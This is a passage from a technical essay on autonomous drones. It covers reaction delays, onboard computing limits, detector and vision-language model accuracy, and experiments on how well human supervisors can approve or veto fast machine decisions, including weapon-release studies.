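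Delay matters more if the drone swerves. Falanga and colleagues (2019), in *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, analysed a drone that wants to arrive as soon as possible and therefore keeps its forward speed while it moves sideways. In a simplified version, moving sideways by a distance s takes √(2s/a), and the highest safe speed is

v = d / (T + √(2s/a))

The drone takes about 0.32 s to move half a metre sideways, which is less time than a delay of 500 ms. At a range of 10 m, it can fly at 27 m/s with a delay of 50 ms, but only at 12 m/s with a delay of 500 ms.

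The simplified formula is slightly optimistic, because a drone with four rotors has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) adds the time this tilt takes. It then compares several navigation methods on a task in which a drone flying straight at constant speed had to avoid a pole, with ten attempts at each speed. The task was run both with perfect distance information and with distances estimated from two cameras, to separate the effect of delay from the effect of sensor errors.

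Some drones can detect objects much farther than 10 m away. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) describes a system that keeps drones away from other aircraft. Its developers calculate that its cameras can reliably detect a six-rotor drone at 287 m and a larger vertical take-off aircraft at 525 m, which leaves about 14 s and 13 s respectively if the drone and the other aircraft are flying straight at each other. The developers call this time short and treat it as a reason to compute on board. But it is several times as long as the assumed three-second judgement, so a supervisor could well review such alerts if they come one at a time.

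### Dodging thrown objects

An ordinary camera takes whole images at a fixed rate. In an event camera, each pixel works independently and sends a signal within microseconds when the brightness at that point changes. If the camera is still, a wall produces almost no signals and a passing ball produces a burst of them. Detecting the ball is harder on a flying drone, because the drone's movement shifts the whole scene across the sensor. The wall then produces signals too, and the software has to separate the ball from everything else.

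*How Fast Is Too Fast?* tested its analysis by throwing objects at a drone with an event camera. Slides from the University of Zurich give a top speed of 3.5 m/s for these tests, with the drone's own computer searching for objects 100 times a second. In *Dynamic obstacle avoidance for quadrotors with event cameras*, Falanga, Kleber and Scaramuzza (2020) used the timing of the camera's signals to tell moving objects from the background, which reduced the delay of the whole algorithm to 3.5 ms. Their drone dodged objects that approached at up to 10 m/s.

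A ball at that speed covers 3 m in 300 ms. If the drone responds to a ball 3 m away by accelerating sideways at 10 m/s², it moves about 44 cm before the ball arrives when the response delay is 3.5 ms, 34 cm when it is 40 ms, and only 3 cm with a human pilot's delay of 220 ms. These figures ignore the time the drone takes to tilt. If the drone has to move 40 cm to avoid the ball, it succeeds with the event camera's 3.5 ms delay but is hit with the 40 ms delay, and a human pilot would be too late with either camera.

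Not every fast system was reliable. In *EVDodgeNet*, Sanket, Parameshwara and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks in simulation to dodge objects with an event camera and reported success in 70% of real trials, which included objects of unfamiliar shape and a test in low light. Reversing the control rule was enough to make the drone pursue an object instead of avoiding it. A supervisor therefore cannot tell from the measured delay what a drone will do with an object it has detected, because people decide that when they write the rule.

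Event cameras can work less well when a drone flies slowly. In *Monocular Event-Based Vision for Obstacle Avoidance with a Quadrotor* (2024), drones avoided stationary obstacles indoors, outdoors and in the dark, but they collided more at 1 m/s than at 5 m/s. The camera responds to change, and its view changes less when the drone flies slowly. Slowing a drone down so that a supervisor has more time may therefore cause more mistakes for the supervisor to catch.

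Two papers deal with other parts of the delay. The drone in *Learning Event-based Obstacle Avoidance via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) turns event data directly into control commands, and it avoided obstacles in real flights, including some in low light. This design may leave no separate list of obstacles for a person or a simpler program to check. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) extends the Zurich analysis to encounters in which both the drone and the obstacle move, and it includes the time the software takes to decide that a radar reading is a real threat. Waiting for three readings taken 50 ms apart makes that decision more reliable but adds at least 100 ms.

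### Racing against champions

Drone racing offers a direct comparison between software and skilled people. Human pilots steer a drone by radio through a series of gates while watching video from it in a headset. According to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*, the autonomous system Swift raced three human champions in June 2022 in a hangar at Dübendorf airport. The course had seven square gates and a 75 m lap, and the first drone to complete three laps won. All the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, and the pilots had a week to practise.

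Swift won 15 of the 25 races. Its best time was 17.5 s, half a second faster than the best human time. On average it left the starting podium 120 ms before the pilots, which accounts for roughly a quarter of that lead. Swift also took tighter turns, perhaps because it had learned to optimise over a longer stretch of the course than pilots, who plan about one gate ahead.

The comparison was not perfectly even. Swift had a motion sensor, while the pilots could not feel the drone accelerate. But the pilots' cameras took 120 images a second, and Swift's took only 30.

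Swift lost ten races. It hit a gate in four, collided with its opponent in four, and was slower in two. Its software did not take the opponent into account and always flew for the fastest expected time, even with a safe lead, whereas the human pilots could slow down when they were ahead.

Swift also needed a motion-capture system, which a drone outside a laboratory wouldn't have, to record its exact position in flight before the races so that the team could correct the simulation. Its gate detector could fail if the track looked different from the training images. Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots* summarises a commentary by the roboticist Guido de Croon, who listed wind, changing light, less clearly defined gates and other drones among the problems still to solve.

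De Croon's own group at Delft University of Technology addressed some of these problems with MonoRace, which it entered in a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The organisers supplied the drones and set the course in a hall without motion capture. They allowed no outside positioning aids or precise measurement of the track. Each drone weighed just under a kilogram and carried a motion sensor and a single camera. MonoRace's control network had three layers of 64 neurons, which made it small enough to run on the flight controller. The drone reached 28 m/s.

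MonoRace won the knockout tournament against three human world champions. The official results give no finishing times for its opponents in those heats, or for MonoRace in the final, so times from the other heats are better evidence of its speed than the victories. MonoRace flew the two laps in 16.59 s, while the fastest time by a human pilot in the knockout rounds was 19.14 s. Two other teams' drones, however, failed to finish their quarter-finals and lost to human pilots.

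The Delft team trained several versions of the controller, and the faster ones were generally less reliable. The most reliable version took about 23 s to fly the course and completed 38 of 43 flights. A version that took about 17 s completed five of seven. Both results are respectable for racing, where a crash usually does little more than break a propeller, but five failures in 43 flights would be far too many above a crowd.

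The camera cable sometimes touched other electronics, which corrupted the images and gave the drones an unplanned test. One drone completed the course with half of its images corrupted, because the software discarded the bad parts and estimated the drone's position from the motion sensor and a model of the drone. In another flight, with 75% of the images corrupted, the drone flew more than 25 m without a valid image, passed through one gate and crashed into the next. Continuing on an estimate makes sense in a race, but for other uses designers might prefer a drone that stops when it has no valid images.

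The competition also included a race between four autonomous drones, which *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes as a test of collision avoidance and racing strategy. MonoRace, which could not detect other drones, started first, caught up with the slower ones and flew into one of them.

In *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*, 张 (2026) reported for a Chinese science newspaper that the Delft team's work appeared in *Science Robotics* in October 2026. A newer American race also gives every team the same drone, with one camera and without GPS, laser sensors or a human pilot. Brejlová, in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, follows a Czech team that reached the last ten out of thousands of entrants. Both contests make navigation harder by removing outside help.

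Neither Swift nor MonoRace had to make judgements about people. MonoRace's software looked for square gates of a known size at roughly known positions, and it relies so heavily on their shape that it would fail with a round gate. Dodging a ball is similarly simple, because a drone should avoid any fast object on a collision course. Telling a soldier from a farmer, or a rescuer from a looter, requires information that may not be visible. A delay of 40 ms only means that software would make such mistakes sooner, and a lap time doesn't measure how often it would make them.

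### A computer on the ground

Bala and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University expected their 36-core ground server to decode the drone's compressed video easily, but it took 541 ms per image. The server could decode 62 images a second, twice as many as the drone sent, so it had plenty of capacity, yet each image still came out late.

The cause was the decoding software, which took longer to deliver each image when it spread the work over more processor threads. Different software cut the decoding time to 32 ms, which shortened the whole loop from about 1,036 ms to the 527 ms mentioned earlier. Blakley (2024), in *New Tech Report*, describes tests at the same university with different networks, server locations and decoding software, which also showed that the bottleneck was decoding, not the network. In the improved loop, the mobile network accounts for only 69 ms, while the drone's own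 camera, compression, Wi-Fi and mechanics account for 426 ms. A faster mobile network would therefore have done little to shorten this drone's loop, before or after the software change.

The team then used the slalom of flags to measure how delay affects flight. They divided the drone's time on an empty course by its time with the flags in place, so a score of 1 would mean that the flags did not slow it down. With flags 2 to 3 m apart, the drone scored between 0.13 and 0.20. Adding 250 ms of delay roughly halved these scores. With 500 ms added, the drone's completion rate on the tightest course fell below 80%.

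The team tried three neural networks for estimating distance, which took between 61 and 132 ms per image. The fastest scored best on the two wider courses, but the slowest and most accurate scored best on the tightest one, because a small error there meant hitting a flag.

An experienced pilot flew the same courses with the same drone, using its live video, and scored between 0.46 and 0.76. Despite the video delay and human reaction time, the pilot flew several times as fast as the software. This was probably because the pilot knew the course and could plan ahead, while the software reacted only to what the camera showed. The comparison includes only one pilot, who was also an author of the paper.

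The software did better than the pilot at keeping a moving robot in the centre of the picture. It scored between 0.67 and 0.78 at various speeds, and the pilot scored between 0.48 and 0.73. Following an object calls for constant small corrections and hardly any planning.

On-board computing can be slower than sending images to the ground. In *A3D*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues ran a navigation network on a Jetson Nano, a small computer that a drone can carry, and each decision took 0.709 s. Limits on power and weight keep such computers slow. Over a very weak link, a desktop computer on the ground took more than 1.5 s, mostly for transmission. Zeng and colleagues therefore built a system that switches between the two during flight, depending on the connection. On a campus route, their drone flew up to 18% farther before it strayed off course.

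Switching makes sense for navigation but complicates supervision. A person at the ground computer would miss the decisions the drone made on board, so what they saw would depend on the strength of the radio signal rather than on how important each decision was.

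## Bench tests of the limits of computing on a small drone

A drone that computes on board doesn't need a radio link to react, but it has to lift its computer and run it from the battery that keeps it in the air. Data-centre models need far more memory and power than a small drone can supply, so designers use smaller ones. The choice of model also affects human control, because a model that recognises objects late leaves a supervisor little time to respond, and one that outputs only a label and a score gives the supervisor little information to judge by.

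### Power, weight and heat

Suppose a drone weighs 1 kg, needs 150 W to hover and has a 50 Wh battery, so it can fly for 20 minutes. A computer shortens the flight by drawing power and adding weight, and the power needed to hover grows roughly as weight^1.5. The table shows how much flight time the drone would lose with each of three computers.

| Computer | Power | Weight | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
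| None | 0 W | 0 g | 20 min |
| Small | 1 W | 10 g | 19.6 min |
| Medium | 25 W | 80 g | 15.5 min |
| Large | 130 W | 400 g | 7.9 min |

The medium computer resembles the Jetson Orin NX, made by the chipmaker NVIDIA. It weighs about 80 g, according to *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Lifting it takes 18 W, nearly as much as running it. The large computer draws the maximum power that NVIDIA lists for its Jetson T5000 module, and its weight is a guess. It would shorten the flight by more than half, and the motors might not be able to lift it.

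Simple vision tasks use much less than these maximum figures. In *A Trade-off Analysis of Latency, Accuracy, and Energy in Task Offloading Strategies* (2024), Erbayat, Zou and colleagues ran object detectors on a Jetson Orin Nano, a smaller model. The larger of their two detectors used 0.24 J per image above standby, or about 3.5 W if it ran continuously. They consider this negligible compared with the power needed to hover. For a drone of this size, the computer's weight can therefore matter more than the power it uses.

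Jetson Orin modules weigh too much and draw too much power for drones of a few tens of grams. *Roofline Model for UAVs* (Krishnan, Wan and colleagues, 2022) gives the battery capacity of one such drone as 240 mAh, or about 0.9 Wh. An Orin Nano in its 7 W mode would empty that battery in less than eight minutes even with the motors off, and an Orin NX weighs more than the whole drone. Designers instead use chips that draw about a hundredth as much power. The paper studies one that runs a navigation network at 64 milliwatts.

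Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and a hot chip has to slow down or switch off. A metal heatsink cools the chip but adds weight. The calculator that Krishnan and colleagues use gives 162 g of heatsink for a 30 W computer and 81 g for a 15 W one, or 5.4 g per watt. A drone may need less, because its propellers blow air over the computer.

### Memory size and bandwidth

The computer has to hold in memory all of a model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its output. Seven billion parameters take up 14 GB at 16 bits each, or 3.5 GB at 4 bits each. A data-centre model with a trillion parameters would need 500 GB even at 4 bits, about 30 times the memory of the largest Orin NX.

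Much smaller models can also be too large. *OpenFlyV2* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) compares its navigation model with four others only in simulation, because none of the four fitted into the drone's 16 GB of memory. Running short of memory can also slow a model down out of proportion to its size. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026) describes tests on a graphics card that stood in for a drone's computer. A model with 1.8 billion parameters answered a question in 2.3 s on average, while one with 11 billion took 31 s. The larger model took 13 times as long, though it was only six times the size, partly because the card didn't have enough memory.

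These were vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. They produce it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chip has to read nearly all the parameters from memory, so memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read per second, sets an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth / size of the model in memory

The next table applies this formula to a model of seven billion parameters at 4 bits, using the specifications that NVIDIA publishes.

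| Computer | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano 8GB | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 7–25 W | 29 |
| Orin NX 16GB | 16 GB | 102 GB/s | 10–40 W | 29 |
| AGX Orin 64GB | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 15–60 W | 59 |
| T4000 | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–70 W | 78 |
| T5000 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–130 W | 78 |

On the Orin NX, the time per token grows roughly in proportion to the size of the model, as expected. Wu and colleagues measured 0.032 s per token for a model with two billion parameters, 0.062 s for four billion and 0.110 s for seven billion. If the parameters took 4 bits each, the software took a little over three times the theoretical minimum with each model. At these speeds, a 40-token explanation takes 1.3 s with the smallest model and 4.4 s with the largest.

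More arithmetic power speeds up a model less than proportionally. According to NVIDIA, the T5000 can do 72% more calculations per second than the T4000 with the same bandwidth. It runs one model of 14 billion parameters only 9% faster, but another of 12 billion about 50% faster, so bandwidth is not the only limit. The published rates, around 100 tokens a second for the first model, exceed what the formula allows for a single request. NVIDIA was probably serving several requests at once or using software that guesses several tokens ahead, so a drone handling a single request may not reach that speed.

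NVIDIA's next small module, the Jetson Orin Nano 2, should arrive in the first half of 2027. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *英伟达发布全新机器人计算机* (2026), reports that it will run models twice as fast as its predecessor because it has better processor cores and more bandwidth. Its nominal computing power rises only from 67 to 78 trillion operations per second. It will still have 8 GB of memory, so it will mainly benefit models that already fit.

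### When a faster computer slows the drone

Krishnan and colleagues wanted to know when a better computer makes a drone fly faster. They used the braking formula given earlier for the highest safe speed, with the time between decisions as the delay, and plotted that speed against the number of decisions per second. For a drone that can brake at 50 m/s² and sense obstacles 10 m away, the highest safe speed is 9.2 m/s at one decision a second, 27.0 m/s at ten and 31.1 m/s at a hundred. Even with infinitely fast decisions, it would be only 31.6 m/s.

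The curve rises steeply and then flattens into a "roofline". To the left of the bend, which Krishnan and colleagues call the knee point, a faster computer or sensor lets the drone fly faster. To the right, only stronger motors, less weight or a sensor with a longer range would increase its speed. A heavier computer lowers the whole roofline, because the same motors can't brake a heavier drone as hard.

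Suppose a drone with a light computer makes ten decisions a second, can brake at 10 m/s² and can sense 10 m ahead. Its safe speed is 13.2 m/s. A heavier computer makes decisions five times as often, at 50 a second, but its weight reduces the drone's braking to 7 m/s². The safe speed falls by 11%, to 11.7 m/s.

Krishnan and colleagues found the same effect when they applied their model to a small consumer drone, the DJI Spark. An NVIDIA computer could run a steering network 230 times a second, but it weighed 280 g plus a 162 g heatsink. A 47 g Intel device ran the network 150 times a second, yet gave the drone a higher safe speed. Halving the NVIDIA computer's power without slowing it down would have raised the safe speed by 75%, solely because the heatsink would have been lighter.

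A larger drone, the AscTec Pelican, has its knee point at 43 decisions a second. A program that mapped the drone's surroundings and planned a path made only 1.1 decisions a second, which limited the drone to 2.3 m/s. Two neural networks made 55 and 178 decisions a second. Both exceeded the knee point, so the faster one did not make the drone fly any faster. Designers could have used its spare capacity for a larger model or a lighter computer.

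In the model, adding a second computer so that the two could check each other's output lowered the Pelican's safe speed by 33%. A run-time monitor, a much simpler program that only checks for broken limits, needs far less hardware.

To test the model, Krishnan and colleagues built four drones and flew them towards an obstacle 3 m away, with five attempts at each speed. The model overestimated the safe speed by 5% to 9.5%. For the lightest drone it predicted 2.13 m/s, but the drone stopped reliably only up to 1.9 m/s. These are good results for such a simple model. However, the published figures give the heaviest drone a weight of about 1,830 g and its four motors a total lift of about 1,740 g, so at least one of them must be wrong. The comparisons for the Spark and the Pelican were calculated for older computers and not tested in flight.

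A more serious weakness is that the model treats decisions per second as if they determined the delay. The ground server in the Carnegie Mellon tests decoded many images a second but delivered each one late, so the model would have put its decoding delay at 16 ms instead of 541 ms. The model is a good guide to whether a computer is too heavy, but engineers still have to measure how long the system takes to respond to an image.

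### Making models fit

The simplest remedy is to use a smaller model. Erbayat and colleagues compared two versions of YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on drone videos of streets. They measured accuracy by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects, draws inaccurate boxes around them or reports objects that aren't there.

| | Small detector | Larger detector |
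|---|---|---|
| Time per image on board | 29 ms | 67 ms |
| Time per image through a ground server | 32 ms | 36 ms |
| Energy per image on board | 0.06 J | 0.24 J |
| Accuracy, medium-sized objects | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| Accuracy, small objects | 1.7 | 5.1 |

The small detector is more than twice as fast as the larger one and uses a quarter of the energy, but it loses almost half the accuracy on medium-sized objects and two thirds on small ones. Both detectors have low accuracy, partly because their training images showed larger objects. Running them on a nearby server removes most of the speed difference. Shrinking and compressing the images for transmission lowered the larger detector's accuracy on medium-sized objects by less than one point.

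Another remedy is to store the parameters less precisely, a technique called quantisation. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts a model to a quarter of its size. In *An Open MCU-Embedded Platform for Real-Time Onboard Vision*, Nedelcu and Florea (2026) found that their person detector kept most of its accuracy at 8 bits, but some other designs that had looked strong at 32 bits became unsuitable after conversion. Safety therefore depends on testing the converted model, since that is the version the drone will use.

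Pruning removes parameters or parts of the input that contribute little to a model's output. Wu and colleagues' model divides images into small pieces and discards the three quarters that match the instruction least. Together with lower precision and faster software, this made the model seven to nine times as fast. However, the discarded pieces may show something important, such as a bystander when the instruction is to find a red bag. A separate program on their drone provides some protection by using distance measurements to avoid obstacles.

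Compression can speed up a model without reducing its accuracy. Liu and colleagues replaced the four past images in their model's input with a compact summary of what the drone had passed and how it had moved. The input shrank by at least half, and the part of the model that computes movements took 20 ms instead of 80. In 1,100 simulated flights, the success rate rose from 49.8% to 53.5%, probably because the summary covered a longer stretch of the flight than the images did.

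Specialized chips can save a lot of power, but the rest of the system may limit how much they help. Krishnan and colleagues examined a chip called Navion, which estimates a drone's position 172 times a second on 2 milliwatts. Mapping and planning still had to run elsewhere, so they estimated that the whole cycle would take 810 ms. The 64-milliwatt chip runs its complete navigation network only six times a second, below the tiny drone's knee point of 26. On the board that Nedelcu and Florea built, the USB connection to the accelerator was the bottleneck. Sending images in the camera's own format halved the data and raised the rate from about 26 to 40 detections a second.

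Chips modelled on neurons save power in a different way. Their artificial neurons send a signal only when their input has changed enough, so the chips use very little power while nothing moves. They suit event cameras, whose pixels also respond only to change. But the chips need networks designed or converted for them, so engineers can't load a standard detector without converting it first.

A drone can also share the work with a ground computer. In *Cloud, Edge, or Split?*, Azimi, Farahani and colleagues (2026) timed a vision-language model of only 256 million parameters as it answered questions about power lines and bridges. In the split version, the drone's computer processed the image and a server produced the text.

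| Average connection | All on the drone | All on the server | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Mbit/s | 2.77 s | 3.87 s | 3.59 s |
| 43.5 Mbit/s | 2.73 s | 0.83 s | 2.19 s |
| 65 Mbit/s | 2.73 s | 0.77 s | 2.17 s |

Splitting was never the fastest option, but it cut the energy the drone's computer used for each answer from 26 to 15 J and its peak graphics memory by 45%. Azimi and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were correct. Their times show that the wait for a vision-language model can be almost as long as the wait for a person.

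### What detectors miss

A camera with a 90-degree field of view covers a width of 200 m at a distance of 100 m. If its images are 640 pixels wide, a person half a metre across appears less than two pixels wide at that distance, and eight pixels wide at 20 m. A camera with four times as many pixels in each direction helps, but it gives the computer 16 times as much data. Designers often shrink the images before inference.

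Erbayat and colleagues tested a small detector and a larger one. In the video with the smallest objects, the small detector found 2% of them and the larger one 6%, by a strict measure that also requires accurate boxes around the objects. With medium-sized objects, they found 13% and 22%. Detectors trained on aerial images should do better, but those images have to resemble what the camera will record. Nedelcu and Florea generated artificial training images to match their camera's height, resolution, light and weather, but they caution that detectors trained on artificial images are usually less accurate on real ones.

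For a supervisor with a veto, detecting objects from farther away matters more than saving milliseconds, so the fastest detector can leave the least time to intervene. The larger detector takes 38 ms longer per image, during which a drone at 25 m/s flies about 1 m. The supervisor gains time if the larger detector recognises an object even 2 m farther away, and gains almost a full second if the difference is 25 m.

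Other errors have little to do with computing power. A camera can't record what is behind a wall or thick smoke, so even a larger model can only guess at it. Darkness and movement blur the image. Two objects may look alike from above, which makes decoys useful in war. To tell them apart, a drone needs information the image doesn't contain, such as where one of them came from.

Confidence scores are supposed to help identify such errors. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right only if developers have checked that about nine in ten detections with that score are correct, and the check holds only for images similar to those they tested. Many classifiers divide a fixed total score among the categories they were trained on, so an unfamiliar object can still receive a high score for one of them.

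Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a search drone takes 1,000 photographs and ten of them show a person. The detector finds nine of the ten and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other 990 photographs. That makes nine correct alarms and about 20 false ones, so more than two thirds of the alarms are wrong.

Taking more images per second does little to prevent misidentification. If a rock looks like a person from one angle, a camera that takes 30 images a second will record nearly the same misleading view 30 times. Those 30 detections provide little more evidence than one, though they may look convincing. Flying around the rock would provide better evidence, but a fast drone may not have time.

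### Drones that follow written instructions

Vision-language models let a person tell a drone in ordinary words what to look for, without training a new detector. They also create new kinds of error, because the model must match the words to the object they refer to.

The drone that Wu and colleagues built completed 91 of 101 real tasks, such as finding a yellow pillow and then hovering in front of a refrigerator. Most failures happened because the drone couldn't reach the right position, and none was a collision. It failed to find the fifth tree in a row, and a spoon in a kitchen was too small for it to recognise. When several objects looked alike, an ambiguous instruction could send it to the wrong one. In separate tests, it succeeded 17 times out of 20 in dim light, and as often when a person suddenly stepped into its path. With so few flights, the true success rate in each of these tests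 could plausibly be anywhere between about 62% and 97%.

Liu and colleagues flew a larger drone to buildings and other landmarks at ten outdoor sites, and it succeeded in only 160 of 300 flights. The tasks differed too much to judge which model is better from the two success rates. Most failures happened because the drone picked the wrong landmark or turned too far. It succeeded in 46% of flights on university campuses and 56% elsewhere. Liu and colleagues think this is because campus buildings tend to look alike. An observer judged each flight and ended those that clearly left the route.

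A larger model might not have helped much. Liu and colleagues also tested whether models could mark a described object in an aerial image. Their own model, whose language and vision part has 0.8 billion parameters, succeeded in 64.4% of cases. An open model with nine billion parameters succeeded in 64.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which runs in a data centre, in 63.2%. All three therefore failed in more than a third of cases. The small model had trained on such images and the other two were general-purpose, so the result shows how far specialised training can compensate for size.

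### Whether fast decisions are harder to explain

The tests only partly support the expectation that the smallest models make the fastest decisions and explain and record the least. If both were true, people would know least about the decisions they have no time to review, which would be bad for human control.

Tests by Wu and colleagues and by Erbayat and colleagues show that smaller versions of the same model run faster on the same computer. But models of the same size can also differ greatly in speed. Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LiteVLA-H*, and Azimi and colleagues each used a model with 256 million parameters. The model in *LiteVLA-H* described a scene in 0.15 s, whereas the one Azimi and colleagues used took 2.76 s to answer a question. Williams and colleagues had a more powerful computer. Azimi and colleagues' model also cut each image into 5 to 17 tiles, which probably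 accounts for much of the difference.

Engineers can sometimes explain the decisions of the fastest part of a drone's software. On the drone that Wu and colleagues built, the language model outputs a destination, and a conventional planner computes the path more than 200 times a second. The planner uses no machine learning, so engineers can read its rules and work out why the drone turned left. The racing drone MonoRace, described earlier, computes its commands even faster with a tiny neural network, and nobody can read a reason from that network's parameters. Both programs are small and fast, so whether engineers can explain a decision depends on the type of program.

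A small model can also describe what is in front of the drone. Williams and colleagues' model produces a flight command in 51 ms, or one to three sentences about the scene in 150 to 165 ms. When they trained it only on flight commands, it largely lost the ability to describe scenes, scoring 0.31 for captions compared with 0.82 after mixed training. The mixed training lowered the success rate of its actions only from 84.2% to 83.1%. These results suggest that designers give up little speed or accuracy by keeping the ability to describe, although the timings cover the model alone, without the camera or the motors.

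However, the model's description may not explain why the drone moved as it did. The model writes the description in response to a separate request, and nothing guarantees that it gives the cause of the command. It may mention a tree when the drone turned because of a shadow. Liu and colleagues' model likewise produces either text or movements, depending on the task, and they leave doing both at once for future work.

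A person needs about five seconds to read a 20-word explanation, and in that time the model that Williams and colleagues built can issue about a hundred more commands. Even a perfect explanation of a single turn would therefore come too late for a supervisor to veto it. Written explanations are useful for decisions that stay valid for a while, such as which building to fly to, because a supervisor could reject the wrong building before the drone gets there.

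Recording is easy for models of any size. The drone that Liu and colleagues flew computes 12 waypoints ten times a second, with four numbers for each. Storing all these numbers would take less than 7 MB an hour. At the average image size that Azimi and colleagues measured, ten images a second would take up about 30 GB an hour, which fits on a memory card but is too much for a weak radio link. A drone of a few tens of grams may not have enough storage for the images, whatever model it runs.

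Such a record can be more useful than a sentence from the model. If it includes the image, the output and the exact software version, engineers can run the same image again, then cover parts of it to see which ones affect the result. This analysis takes hours, so it can help people set better limits for the next flight but can't help a supervisor stop the current one.

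## Experiments on people who supervise fast machines

In the earlier veto calculations, a supervisor had three seconds to look at a drone's report and judge it. Experiments with drivers, pilots, students and cadets show how realistic that is, and how often people judge wrongly even when they have enough time.

### From a signal to a judgement

People take roughly 200 to 250 ms to press a button after a light comes on. Choosing between several buttons takes longer, and each doubling of the number of equally likely options adds about the same amount of time (Hick's law). The racing pilots' average of 220 ms was near the lower limit, but a supervisor also has to work out what the screen shows and decide whether the software has made a mistake.

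The largest body of measurements comes from drivers of partly automated cars. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself, then sounds an alarm, and researchers time how long the driver takes to resume control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found mean takeover times between 0.69 s and 19.79 s, with an average of 2.72 s. Three seconds was therefore a fair assumption for an average person in average conditions. In the example of the drone that reports an object 150 m ahead, the operator has 4.75 s to decide. Someone who took the average driver's 2.72 s would have two seconds to spare, but someone who needed 19.79 s would not be ready until 14 seconds after the drone had arrived.

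*Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) draws on a meta-analysis that collected 519 takeover times and identified 18 variables that influence them. These include the driver's age and mental load, what else the driver is doing, the urgency of the situation, and whether the alarm is a sound, a light or a vibration. All 519 figures are group means, so they do not show how long the slowest drivers took. If nine drivers take 2 s and the tenth takes 9 s, the mean is 2.7 s, but a car that allows 3 s does not give the tenth driver enough time.

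A fast takeover can still be unsafe. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study of takeovers on real roads, cites evidence that their safety also depends on the driver's mental load and understanding of the situation. A driver may grab the wheel within a second and only then work out what is happening. A drone supervisor can safely act before understanding the situation if stopping is harmless, but not if stopping lets an attacker through.

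The alarm is a bigger obstacle to applying these times to drones. On real roads, drivers often intervene without a request from the car because they have noticed something themselves. A drone that mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy gives no warning, since its software has not detected the mistake. At best it announces what it is about to do. Takeover times measured after an alarm therefore probably underestimate how long a supervisor needs to catch such errors.

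### Approval and veto

Engineers use "management by consent" for approval by a person in the loop and "management by exception" for a veto by a person on the loop. Suppose a machine proposes 100 actions, five of them wrong. The supervisor has time to examine 60, picked at random, recognises 80% of the wrong ones among those, and never rejects a right one.

| | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Right actions carried out | 57 | 95 |
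| Wrong actions carried out | 0.6 | 2.6 |

On average, requiring approval prevents two more wrong actions than a veto does, but also blocks 38 more right ones. This holds only if the supervisor leaves the other 40 proposals unapproved. A supervisor who falls behind and approves them all unread gets the same result as with a veto.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper ran an experiment in which people supervised simulated remote vehicles in a search for targets. They compared manual control with automation that needed a person's approval to act and automation that acted unless a person vetoed it. Performance was best when the automation needed approval.

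Cummings and Mitchell (2008) tested a veto with a time limit in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. Twelve people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, each spent two half-hour sessions supervising four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Three worked from a table of times and three from a graphic timeline. Another three had the timeline plus software that highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. For the last three, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

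The operators with the veto did best on several measures, but their drones mistakenly destroyed friendly targets more often. We would expect this from the table above, though three people are far too few to establish an error rate. Thirty seconds is ten times the judgement time assumed earlier, so the mistakes probably had more to do with attention than reaction speed.

People who must approve a machine's actions can still miss problems. Olson and Sarter (2001) tested this in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* with thirty Boeing 757 pilots, who flew eight simulated descents while air traffic control sent them instructions. Each descent contained a conflict. Either the instruction had incompatible goals, or the aircraft's automation was going to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots could refuse, but they often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure.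 They did worst when the problem was how the automation would carry out the instruction, particularly when it did more than they expected.

A pilot who agrees to a new altitude might not realise that the software will also change the speed. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Approving an action gives a person control only over the consequences they can foresee, and a drone that shows its operator only a target and a button may omit most of the action's consequences.

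### When people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In earlier work on an aid for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight, Cummings found signs of this bias and found that more automation did not necessarily make controllers perform better.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested for overtrust in AI advice in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. The experimenters first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw eight aerial images for 0.65 s each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, so its advice was worthless. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated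 missile.

In the first experiment, 135 participants changed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed with them. Their accuracy was 72.1% before the advice and 53.8% after a disagreement. In the second, 423 participants changed their answer in 67.3% of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong. Its appearance made little difference, since people changed their answer in 65.1% of disagreements even with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box.

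Whether it is sensible to give way depends on how good the adviser is. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the person is right with probability p, the adviser is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the person is right is

p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + q(1 − p))

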